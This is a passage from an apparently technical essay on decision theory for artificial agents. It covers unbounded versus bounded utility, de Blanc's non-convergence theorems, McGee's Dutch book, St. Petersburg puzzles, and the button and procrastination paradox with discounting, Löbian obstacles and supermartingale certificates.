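Diminishing returns do not solve the problem if utility is still unbounded. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth refuses this game, because 0.6 × √2 is less than 1. But if each win multiplies its wealth by four instead of two, another round is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present utility, so it keeps playing until it is broke. For any unbounded utility, large enough prizes have the same effect.

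### When no expectation exists

In these games the agent knows the odds. A general-purpose agent must also estimate how likely the world is to contain such games and how large the prizes might be.

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment consistent with its observations. He represents an environment as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input, and the agent's utility depends on the output. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined.

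The proof compares two rates of growth. Suppose all computer programs are listed in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, ignoring programs that never finish. B is a version of the busy beaver function, and it eventually overtakes any computable function f. If f(n) were always at least B(n), someone could write a program that finds its own position n in the list, calculates f(n), adds 1 and outputs the result. B(n) would then be at least f(n) + 1, contradicting the assumption. A small extension of this argument shows that B exceeds f infinitely often.

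For each program in the list, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, and for the new input it gives an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. The utilities of these hypotheses therefore grow as fast as B. Their probabilities can't shrink that fast, because de Blanc assumes the prior stays above some positive computable function. So the probability multiplied by the size of the utility is at least 1 for infinitely many hypotheses, and a series with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

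*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and judge whole sequences of observations. The environments that cause the problem in this proof ignore the agent's actions and produce a fixed sequence, so they affect every policy. If utility is unbounded only upwards, each policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined. More experience doesn't help, because some of these environments match everything the agent has seen so far, and those observations haven't lowered their probability. Looking only at differences between policies doesn't help either, because an environment that gives enormous utility after one particular action is also computable.

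A comment under Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) sketches a shorter proof. A computer with a source of random numbers can draw a utility level from a distribution with an infinite average, then search for an outcome at least that good. A prior over all computable random processes gives this one a positive probability, and a positive probability times an infinite average is infinite.

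Such an agent's value estimate is therefore not a martingale at all, and it can't help the agent choose.

De Blanc lists several ways around the theorem. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function, and another is to consider fewer environments. A third is to let utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. The theorem then does not apply, but the expectation may still fail to exist. The last is to use an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility.

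### Bets that are good one at a time

Restricting the agent's beliefs to a single fair coin doesn't remove every difficulty. In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Bookmakers' slang for such a set is a Dutch book. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails:

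| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The list continues forever. Each new loss is twice the previous loss plus 2, and each new win is twice the previous win plus 3. Every bet has a positive expected value.

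If the agent takes all the bets, it always loses 1 overall. For example, if tails first comes on toss 2, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third, and the other bets have no effect. The net loss is also 1 if tails first comes on any other toss. If tails never comes, the agent loses 1 on the first bet.

An agent that takes only the first ten bets expects to gain almost 2. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 3,069 and a 511 in 512 chance of losing 1. Each further bet makes the win larger and rarer, as in double or nothing, and taking every bet eliminates the win.

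McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. He answered the objection that nobody has time for infinitely many bets by saying it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post in favour of bounded utility, quotes his reply at length.

Arntzenius and his co-authors deny that an agent should take all the bets just because each one is favourable. They imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden. Taking any one piece leaves her better off, whatever she decides about the others, but taking them all is a disaster. When there are infinitely many options, there may be no best one, and a plan can be bad even though each part of it is an improvement. Someone facing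 McGee's bets should therefore compare complete sets of bets. Taking any finite number of them is better than taking none, but taking all of them is worse than taking none.

Yudkowsky makes a similar reply in *Trust in Bayes*. He changes the payoffs so that the first N bets have an expected value of exactly N, and says that the puzzle then amounts to letting someone pick any whole number and receive that much money. There is no best number to pick, but this is no reason to stop valuing money beyond some point.

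Arntzenius and colleagues also divide McGee's bets among infinitely many people. For example, four people can share the second bet, each risking $1 to win $2.25. These small bets are favourable even to people with suitable bounded utilities, but the group is certain to lose $1. So the difficulty with infinite sums of expectations can arise even when each person's utility is bounded, provided the supply of people and money is unlimited.

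### The case for a ceiling

These replies work against McGee's argument because it uses infinitely many bets. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) raise a problem that involves only two decisions.

Lin, a hypothetical bettor, values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. In this old puzzle, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the ticket holder $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected payment, so the ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite sum.

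A stranger offers Lin $100 and a ticket to an identical game with a different coin in exchange for this ticket. Lin spends $50 travelling to the stranger's house, where she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid only $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever finite amount the stranger's ticket had paid, so staying at home was certain to leave her $50 better off.

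If Lin foresees such a change of mind, a slightly different set-up makes her pay to avoid free information. The stranger will come to her, tell her what her own ticket has paid, and offer to swap it for the other ticket if she adds $100. Lin knows she will accept, whatever she hears. She now thinks this would be a bad trade, so she pays $50 to prevent the meeting.

The expected value of Lin's ticket is infinite before she learns the result and certain to be finite afterwards. The martingale equation holds only in a degenerate sense, because the average of the possible later values is also infinite. Every one of those values is lower than the present value, so Lin knows in advance that her estimate will fall.

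Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, if an agent would prefer option A to option B whatever the answer to some question, it should prefer A before it knows the answer, even if there are infinitely many answers. Lin breaks this rule because she would prefer the stranger's ticket if she learned what hers had paid, whatever the amount, and would prefer her own if she learned what the stranger's had paid. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the rule with finitely many answers apply equally with infinitely many.

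They also answer Arntzenius and colleagues. Each of Eve's options is worse than some other, so it is hard to blame her for choosing one of them. Lin, however, could have stayed at home, and no other available plan was certain to beat that. One could reply that Lin's earlier and later selves are like two players who each choose rationally and end up with a bad result, but that reply would also undermine the rule for finitely many answers.

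Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without betting or even a utility function. Suppose a lottery's prize is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on, with each prize after the second three times the one before. Suppose we then replace each prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement. For example, a half chance of 9 is better than a sure 3. But the new lottery is identical to the old one, because the chance of winning 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. An agent that likes every replacement must therefore prefer the lottery to itself.

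The numbers here are only an illustration. The argument needs three assumptions: no lottery is better than itself, the agent always prefers a 50% chance of the next prize to the certainty of the current one, and improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, even if it has infinitely many parts.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker version of the third assumption is enough. Suppose a lottery has prizes +1, −3, +9, −27, ... with respective probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16, and so on. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair has a negative expected value. If we instead leave the first prize alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first prize and every pair have positive expected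 values. The agent must therefore either rank the whole lottery both above and below zero or accept that a mixture of good lotteries can be bad.

*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives expected utility from a few axioms about preferences, applies only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. An agent can therefore obey the axioms and still have an unbounded utility function. But if it also uses expected utility to rank infinite lotteries, and any such lottery might come up, its utility must be bounded. Otherwise someone could build a St. Petersburg lottery out of the agent's own utilities, and the rule would fail. The strongest reason for a ceiling on utility is that it lets the agent use the same rule for every lottery.

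### Unbounded but integrable utility

Several people replied to Christiano that an agent may need to rank only the lotteries that its own beliefs allow, not every possible lottery. An unbounded utility function causes no trouble if it is integrable, meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for its expected absolute value to be finite. A comment under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an agent that values each planet in the universe at 1 and believes that the universe has exactly n planets with probability 1/2^n. Its utility has no upper limit, but its expected utility is 2.

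With integrable utility, the value estimate exists and is a martingale. It also keeps two of the main guarantees that bounded utility provides, because its values over time are uniformly integrable. This means that extreme values contribute little to the average at every step. More exactly, for any ε > 0 there is a single cutoff K such that values larger than K in size contribute less than ε to the expected absolute value at every step.

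Double or nothing with a fair coin lacks this property. After n rounds, the agent has 2^n units with probability 1/2^n and nothing otherwise, so its average wealth is always 1. Once 2^n exceeds K, all of that average comes from values above K, so no single cutoff K works for every round.

If the utility U is integrable, its value estimate M_t is uniformly integrable. M_t is the average of U given the history up to time t, so the histories in which |M_t| exceeds K contribute no more to E|M_t| than to E|U|. Their total probability is at most E|U|/K at every t. Since E|U| is finite, a large enough K makes their contribution to it as small as we like, at every t.

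M_t therefore converges with probability 1, and its expected value at any stopping time is the same as at the start. The bound on the estimate's total movement still does not hold in general, because an integrable utility can have infinite variance.

All of this depends on the agent's prior. Suppose another agent also values each planet at 1, but believes that the universe has exactly n planets with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities also add up to 1, but the expected number of planets is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. This agent therefore has no usable value estimate, even though it has the same utility function as the first.

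If an agent's utility is integrable, meaning that its expected absolute value is finite, learning alone can't change that. When the agent observes an event to which it gave probability q > 0, its expected absolute utility grows by a factor of at most 1/q. If the true environment has weight w in the agent's prior, the expected absolute utility in that environment is at most 1/w times the agent's initial expected absolute utility. But if a designer adds a St. Petersburg game with payoffs in utility to the prior, even with a probability of 10^−100, the expectation becomes infinite.

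The dispute is therefore largely about which priors are reasonable. Christiano thinks a realistic agent should give some positive probability to meeting a St. Petersburg game. He says his own beliefs about quantities such as the number of happy people already have an infinite expectation. One reader suggested a "leverage penalty", which would make a hypothesis less probable the more utility it lets the agent control, but was unsure how to define one correctly. Christiano replied that instead of one decision affecting a vast number of people, there could equally be a vast number of people making ordinary decisions. The stakes would then be enormous without anyone having unusual leverage.

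Other readers proposed that an agent should consider only finitely many outcomes at a time. Christiano replies that if an agent might face infinitely many different decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, then the choices of its parents or designers must have had infinitely many possible outcomes.

De Blanc's theorems show that, under a prior over all computable environments, no computable, unbounded utility is integrable. A designer who wants an artificial agent to have an integrable utility of this kind must therefore leave out some computable environments or make their probabilities depend on the utilities they offer, and the agent's beliefs about the world would then depend partly on what it wants.

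### Tiny probabilities

Another response is to keep utility unbounded but ignore very unlikely outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show the appeal and the drawbacks of this approach in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

In one thought experiment, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

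Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of choice under risk must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory favors giving up any sure prize for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes rules out a tiny increase in risk, however large the extra prize. An intransitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A theory based on expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper bound, and timid exactly when it has one.

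Ignoring small probabilities avoids recklessness, but it can make plans unstable. Consider an agent that plays double or nothing with a 60% chance of winning each round, values wealth linearly and ignores any outcome with a probability below 1%. At the start, it has a 1.008% chance of winning nine rounds in a row and a 0.6% chance of winning ten, so it plans to stop after nine. If it wins all nine, its chance of winning the next round is still 60%, too large to ignore, so it plans to play nine more. It never chooses to stop, so it goes broke with probability 1, just like the agent that ignores nothing.

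Ignoring small probabilities also breaks a rule that most decision theorists accept for finite lotteries. Christiano notes that mixing several lotteries can push the probability of one of their outcomes below the threshold, so a mixture of improvements can be worse than what it replaced.

Arntzenius and colleagues would rather allow unbounded utility and still take small probabilities into account. Their example is Methuselah, who will give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life is long enough. These preferences seem coherent, but if his beliefs match the true chances, only an unbounded utility function can represent them. They think decision theory should describe how Methuselah can best get what he wants, not require him to want something else. They accept that some perfectly rational agents in his position will come to ruin. Such agents would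 benefit from being able to bind themselves to a plan.

In double or nothing, letting an agent commit to a number of rounds helps only a little. The agent will no longer play forever, but a larger number always gives it higher expected utility, and committing to just 50 rounds makes ruin almost certain. Someone who values wealth linearly should consider that a good bet. A designer who dislikes this result has a reason not to give an agent linear utility.

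Russell (2023) studies two arguments for preferring tiny chances of enormous prizes and finds that all the consistent views are "very strange". Bounded utility also has strange consequences.

### What a ceiling costs

An agent whose utility has a hard cap at 1,024 units is indifferent to any wealth above that, so if it has 5,000 units, it doesn't care if it loses 3,976 of them. A utility that approaches its limit gradually, such as w/(1 + w), avoids this indifference but makes a rich agent extremely cautious. With 1,000 units, the agent's utility is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.99900. It will refuse a gamble with a 0.1% chance of losing everything and a 99.9% chance of winning any finite fortune, because the gamble's expected utility is below 0.999.

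Such caution may be sensible with money, but Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to defend for many other goods. They are especially doubtful about a lower bound on utility, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

It is also unclear where a designer should put the limit. One critic of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a limit low enough to affect practical decisions looks like a failure to notice how much is at stake, while an astronomically high one is in practice no different from having none. Christiano thinks a very high limit would still help, because an agent that could at best achieve some enormous but finite value would have a good reason to keep its options open, learn more about its situation and try to make the best outcomes more likely. A very high limit would also make the agent's estimate converge again, but it would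 do little to restrict the estimate's movements, because the upper bound on the expected total of squared moves grows with the square of the utility's range.

The most discussed objection is that a bounded agent's choices can depend on things it can't affect. Suppose utility is w/(1 + w), where w is all the happiness that ever exists, measured in some large unit. The agent can add 1 unit for certain or take a 60% chance of adding 2. If 2 units already exist, the certain option gives a utility of 0.750 and the gamble 0.747. If 4 units exist, the certain option gives 0.833 and the gamble 0.834. The agent switches from the certain option to the gamble when the existing total passes 3.

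If much of that happiness was in ancient Egypt, the agent should consult an Egyptologist before it acts. The name "Egyptology objection" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who objected to a different theory on the grounds that research on ancient Egypt could not be relevant to whether someone should have children.

The objection is serious only when a decision could add an amount comparable to everything that already exists. If 3 million units exist already, the agent will choose the gamble whether or not the Egyptians were happy, because w/(1 + w) is almost a straight line over the small range at stake.

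With some utility functions, past happiness doesn't affect the agent's choices. For example, if utility is 1 − e^(−w), extra happiness in the past shrinks every gap between the agent's options by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But this function has no lower bound if w can be arbitrarily negative. Among continuous, strictly increasing utility functions, only linear and exponential ones keep choices independent of the past for every possible background, and none of these is bounded both above and below when w can take any value. An agent whose utility is bounded in both directions over that range must therefore sometimes let the distant past affect its choices.

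The agent could instead apply the bounded function only to the difference it makes, ignoring what already exists. *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, a forum discussion of the objection, suggests that this might lead the agent to trade in a circle. The agent buys 100 lottery tickets one at a time, because each is worth its price on its own. Someone then offers a dollar for the whole set. Because the agent's utility is bounded, it values the combined chance of winning at less than a dollar, so it sells the tickets and is back where it started.

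## An agent that can always press the button later

A ceiling on utility rules out the enormous prizes that ruined the bettor, but an agent can still end up with nothing by waiting. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent has a button that it may press at any step. If it first presses at step t, it gets a utility of 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. Later presses add nothing, and an agent that never presses gets 0. Utility always lies between 0 and 1, the agent knows all the rules, and nothing is random.

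### Every press is a mistake

Suppose the agent has reached step t without pressing. It can still press at any later step, so it can get as close to 1 as it likes, and the optimal value V* is 1. No policy attains this value, so V* here means the smallest number that no policy can exceed. Waiting leaves V* at 1, while pressing fixes the agent's utility at 1 − 1/t and so lowers V* by 1/t. An agent that refuses to lose any optimal value will therefore wait forever and get 0.

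Randomizing the time of the press doesn't help. If a policy makes its first press at step t with probability p_t, its expected utility is the sum of p_t(1 − 1/t) over all t. The probabilities add up to at most 1 and every reward is less than 1, so the total is less than 1. Delaying the press by one step improves any policy that ever presses.

Keeping track of the past doesn't help either, although it does in a similar problem from *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020). There, the agent's utility is its long-run average reward per step. A fixed rule that looks only at the current state earns either 0 or 1 − 1/i for some i, but a rule that uses the history can earn 1. One arrangement with this property is a ladder on which the agent can either collect 1 − 1/i and stay on rung i, or collect nothing and climb to the next rung. If it collects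 i times on each rung i before climbing, the steps spent climbing become a negligible share of all steps, and its average reward approaches 1. The button gives a reward only once, so its agent can't collect a reward and then climb to a larger one.

The difficulty arises because the agent insists on the best policy when none exists. A less demanding agent can follow the rule "press as soon as pressing would forgo at most 0.01 of reward", so it presses at step 100 and earns 0.99.

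### Thrifty and equalizing strategies

In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage characterised the optimal strategies for a wide class of gambling problems, including what an agent needs besides avoiding losses of V*. They assumed only finitely additive probabilities. Sudderth restated the result for ordinary, countably additive probabilities in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972), and added conditions for a strategy to come within ε of the best. The difference matters for the button because, under finite additivity, an agent could draw its pressing step from all the positive whole numbers with equal probability, as in the earlier example of a foregone conclusion. For any given step, it would press later with probability 1, so its expected payment would be exactly 1.

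A strategy is thrifty if it never loses optimal value on average. It is equalizing if the optimal value it keeps eventually turns into utility. A strategy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing.

The proof follows V* along the agent's history. V* is a supermartingale under every policy, and for a bounded utility it stays within fixed limits, so it converges with probability 1 by the same upcrossing argument as before. Then

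V*(h_0) ≥ E[lim V*(h_t)] ≥ E[U].

The left-hand inequality holds because V* can't rise on average. The right-hand one follows from comparing V* with the agent's value estimate M_t. No policy can be worth more than V*, so M_t ≤ V*(h_t) at every step. By Lévy's zero–one law, M_t converges to the actual utility U, so U is at most the limit of V*. A policy is optimal if V*(h_0) equals E[U], which happens only if both inequalities are equalities. Equality on the left means the policy is thrifty, and equality on the right means it is equalizing. Dubins and Sudderth prove this result in essentially the same way in *Countably Additive Gambling and Optimal Stopping*, with extra conditions for unbounded utilities.

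The two inequalities divide the shortfall of any policy into value lost along the way and value kept but never collected:

| Policy for the button | Lost along the way | Kept but never collected | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press at step 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Press at step 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Toss a coin, then press at step 10 or never | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Never press | 0 | 1 | 0 |

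Each row adds up to 1. An optimal policy would have zeros in both middle columns, but any policy that might press the button has a positive entry in the "lost" column. A policy that never presses it has a 1 in the other middle column, so it is thrifty but not equalizing.

Dubins and Sudderth also describe V* without mentioning any particular strategy. It is the smallest function that never rises on average, whatever the agent does and whenever it stops, and that ends up at least as high as the utility. For the button, such a function must be at least as large now as after any wait, so it must be at least 1 − 1/s for every future step s. The smallest number that meets all these conditions is 1.

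Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, say that the thrifty-and-equalizing test holds "in great generality". They also give a test that applies in many economic models, which combines an Euler equation with a transversality condition. The Euler equation roughly means that the planner can't gain by shifting a little consumption between neighbouring periods. The transversality condition roughly means that nothing of value stays unused forever. Someone who saves all their money forever can pass the period-by-period check and still fail the transversality condition.

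In some problems every strategy is equalizing, so any thrifty strategy is optimal. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) analyses one such family. For the target-reaching goals described earlier, Chatterjee and colleagues get a similar benefit by assuming that every policy reaches the target or the forbidden region in finite time. Under some technical conditions, they prove that there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. An aircraft with unlimited fuel would violate the assumption, because it could circle its destination forever, with every lap leaving its chance of a safe landing unchanged. With a finite tank, V* falls as the fuel runs low, so circling for too long is no longer thrifty.

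### How continuity repairs the problem

A utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference. Wyeth and Hutter define this by comparing each infinite history with all the others that share its first n steps. As n grows, the highest and lowest utilities in that group must both approach the utility of the original history.

The button's utility fails this test at only one history, the one in which the agent never presses. That history has utility 0, but for every n, some histories that match it for the first n steps have utilities close to 1. The utility passes the test at every history that contains a press, since nothing after the press changes the utility.

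If the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility always has an optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from the compactness of the space of histories. It also follows from Dubins and Savage's two conditions. With finitely many actions, at least one conserves V* at every step, and an agent that always chooses such an action is thrifty. Because the utility is continuous, the range of utilities still possible shrinks to a single number as the history lengthens. V* lies within this range, so it converges to the utility that the agent actually gets. Every policy is therefore equalizing, and a thrifty one is optimal.

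Both finiteness and continuity matter here. An agent that can name any whole number n and immediately receive 1 − 1/n has no best choice, even though the choice involves no delay. With finitely many actions and observations, continuity also implies boundedness. For any tolerance δ, there is a single deadline, the same for every history, after which no event can change the utility by more than δ. Otherwise, there would be histories of every length after which the utility could still change by more than δ. Because each step has only finitely many branches, some infinite history would then keep that possibility open forever, and the utility would not be continuous there. Only finitely many histories lead up to the deadline, so the utility is bounded above and below.

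Continuity of the utility is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. Suppose the agent gets utility 1 no matter when it presses the button. The utility is still discontinuous at the history without a press, but many policies are optimal, such as pressing at once. An agent that checks only whether it is losing optimal value can still fail, because waiting also conserves V*, so it may never press the button.

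Changing what the agent gets for waiting forever can also restore continuity. In problems where the only decision is when to stop, Dubins and Sudderth value an endless run at the limit superior of the amounts the agent could have had by stopping. Under that convention, never pressing is worth 1 and is the only optimal policy. This makes sense for a collector who enjoys owning a painting that keeps gaining value, but not for one who wants to spend the money. Wyeth and Hutter's payoffs are like the second collector's, because the agent has nothing until it presses.

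### The button with discounting

Discounting is the usual way to make utility continuous. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a first press at step t is worth 0.99^t × (1 − 1/t).

| Step of first press | Payment | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.814 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.362 |

Pressing at step 10 or step 11 ties exactly for the best. In general, waiting from step t to step t + 1 helps when

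γ(1 − 1/(t + 1)) > 1 − 1/t,

which simplifies to γ > 1 − 1/t². With γ = 0.99, this is true up to step 9, an equality at step 10 and false from then on.

Never pressing is still worth 0, but it now fails for a different reason. V* stays at 0.814 until step 11. If the agent waits once more, V* falls to 0.8125, and it keeps falling towards zero with every further wait. Waiting forever is now equalizing but not thrifty, so an agent that checks each step for a loss of optimal value will notice the mistake as soon as it waits too long.

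The repair works only if γ is below 1. The best time to press is about step 1/√(1 − γ), which is step 100 for γ = 0.9999 and step 1,000 for γ = 0.999999. As γ approaches 1, the best time moves further into the future, and at γ = 1 there is no best time. This result doesn't settle how heavily the future must be discounted for other purposes, such as expressing the goal as a stream of rewards.

An agent may also have reasons to hurry that are unrelated to its goal. Suppose it doesn't discount, but the button has a 1% chance of breaking before each step. The chance that the button still works at step t is 0.99^t, so the expected utilities are the same as in the table, and the agent presses at step 10 or 11. The utility function is still discontinuous, but the agent's beliefs now make endless waiting unattractive.

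Another possibility is a fixed cost for each step of waiting. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) studies undiscounted stopping problems of this kind. If stopping now costs no more than one further step, the agent should stop, because waiting can't reduce its total cost. The paper therefore considers only policies that stop in such states, which bounds how long any of them can wait.

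For the button, suppose the loss from stopping is the shortfall from 1, and each wait loses 0.01. From step 100 onwards the shortfall, 1/t, is no greater than the loss from one more wait, so the agent can ignore every policy that continues past step 100. The best remaining policy is to press at step 10, which yields 0.9 minus 0.09 for nine waits, or 0.81. If waiting loses nothing, the observation doesn't rule out any policies, because the shortfall never reaches zero.

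### The procrastination paradox

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a logical version of the problem in a 2013 technical report, *The Procrastination Paradox*. In this version the agent gets the same reward whenever it presses the button, so it gains nothing by waiting. It fails to press because it trusts its own later reasoning.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a precise form. At each step the agent presses by default, but it may do nothing if it can prove that doing nothing leads to a result at least as good. If it does nothing, an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons as follows:

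1. The next agent will either press the button or have a proof that doing nothing is just as good.
2. If the next agent has such a proof, its conclusion is true.
3. Either way, the button's goal will be met, so doing nothing now is as good as pressing.

The agent therefore does nothing. The next agent reasons in the same way, as do all the others, and none of them ever presses.

The problem is in the second step, where the agent assumes that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, that system must prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable, it is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of the usual kind can't even prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is stronger. It implies that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it already proves. A system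 that could prove this for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't take the second step. It finds no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. But the same limitation stops it from approving harmless changes to its own program if the new version would also act on proofs in ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle and point out that ZFC avoids the paradox because of it. A designer who removes the obstacle by giving agents more trust in their successors has to make sure the paradox doesn't come back. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results on the larger question of whether agents can trust their successors in general, for agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs.

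Discounting also helps with the logic. Fallenstein and Soares use an earlier result that there is an infinite sequence of sound formal systems in which each proves that the next is correct about a limited class of statements, those that a finite check would expose if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" is in this class. "Someone will eventually press the button" isn't, because no finite wait can prove it false. But a comparison between two discounted totals is in the class if the rewards and weights are computable, because the rewards after step T can't add more than the weight that remains. An agent that reasons about discounted totals can therefore approve an endless series of successors without the unlimited trust that causes the paradox.

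### Promises without a press

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that it reappears in almost the same form in a probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano and others designed to get around the Löbian obstacle.

A version with reflective oracles shows what goes wrong. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program consults the oracle. If the question is whether a probability is above 0.5 and it is exactly 0.5, the oracle may give either answer or pick one at random, which lets it avoid contradictions.

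Consider an infinite line of agents, one for each step, and let b_i be the probability that agent i or a later one presses the button. Agent i must press if b_{i+1} is less than 1, and otherwise it may either press or not. If some b_i were less than 1, then b_{i+1} would be too, because b_i includes the probability of a later press. Agent i would then have to press, which would make b_i equal to 1, a contradiction. So every b_i must be 1, which means that no agent has to press. The oracle can therefore consistently assign probability 1 to some agent pressing while assigning probability 0 to each particular agent pressing.

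The false forecast stays at 1 at every step, so it satisfies the martingale equation. When nobody presses, any constant forecast does, because the equation only relates each step's forecast to the next. Jia and Zhou's test of a value function also requires the right final payoff, but an endless line of agents has no final step at which to check it.

A Bayesian agent with countably additive beliefs can't make this mistake if it knows its own policy. If each press has probability 0, the probability that the agent ever presses the button is also 0, so its value estimate is 0 from the start. The oracle's forecasts violate countable additivity, much as the foregone conclusions in an earlier example did.

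People disagree about how much the paradox matters. One diagnosis is that it is an induction without a base case, because each agent relies on the next agent's promise to press the button and no agent ever presses it. In a finite universe, the last agent would have nobody to rely on and would press the button itself. A designer could also ensure an eventual press by building in a countdown, so that each agent may hand the task only to a successor with a smaller number.

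Since real agents don't live forever, a sceptic might conclude that the problem will never arise, or that the failure is minor because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite puzzles. The usual reply is that a person can see at once that someone has to press the button. A formal theory of reasoning that doesn't capture this lacks something people understand, and the same gap may affect finite problems too.

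A deadline ensures that the agent presses the button, but the agent may still wait. With the original payments of 1 − 1/t and a deadline at step 1,000, the best policy is to press at step 1,000. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith find a similar pattern in teams that must perform a costly action a certain number of times before a deadline. Each agent would rather leave the work to others. An agent that can't see how its teammates make decisions tends to put off its own share, which the researchers call "critical completion".

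Continuity would restore a kind of base case, because an agent would know that a sufficiently late press is almost worthless. One proposal for reflective oracles is to require continuous utility and then prove that the agents act optimally. But it isn't obvious that people should want continuous utility, because it implies that a wonderful civilisation that lasts until some time t and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever. With a discount of 1% a year, a civilisation that flourishes for only 500 years achieves more than 99% of the value of one that never ends. A smaller discount makes the time t later but doesn't remove it. Someone who rejects this conclusion can still rely on breakdowns, penalties for waiting or deadlines to make an agent act, but must then show that the agent actually faces them.

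### Certificates that an agent will reach its goal

A designer who already has a policy may only want to know whether it will ever reach its goal, which a supermartingale certificate can settle. In the simplest case, the certificate is a nonnegative function W of the current state that falls by at least a fixed amount ε per step, on average, until the system reaches the goal. Since W cannot fall below zero, the expected number of steps to the goal is at most W's starting value divided by ε.

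For the policy "press at step 10", the number of steps left before the press is a certificate, because it falls by 1 at each step. The policy of waiting forever has no certificate. V* is a supermartingale under this policy, but it isn't a certificate because it stays at 1 instead of decreasing.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get certificates from ordinary reinforcement learning. In one design, the goal is to reach some set of states and stay there. The system receives a reward of 0 at each step until it enters the set for good, and 1 at each step from then on. With a discount factor γ, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). W is this maximum minus the policy's value function, so it is zero once the system has arrived for good. Before that, each step on average brings the rewards closer, so they are discounted less, which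 raises the value and lowers W. This rise in value is consistent with the martingale property because the value function discounts rewards to the present step, and the rise disappears when everything is discounted back to the start.

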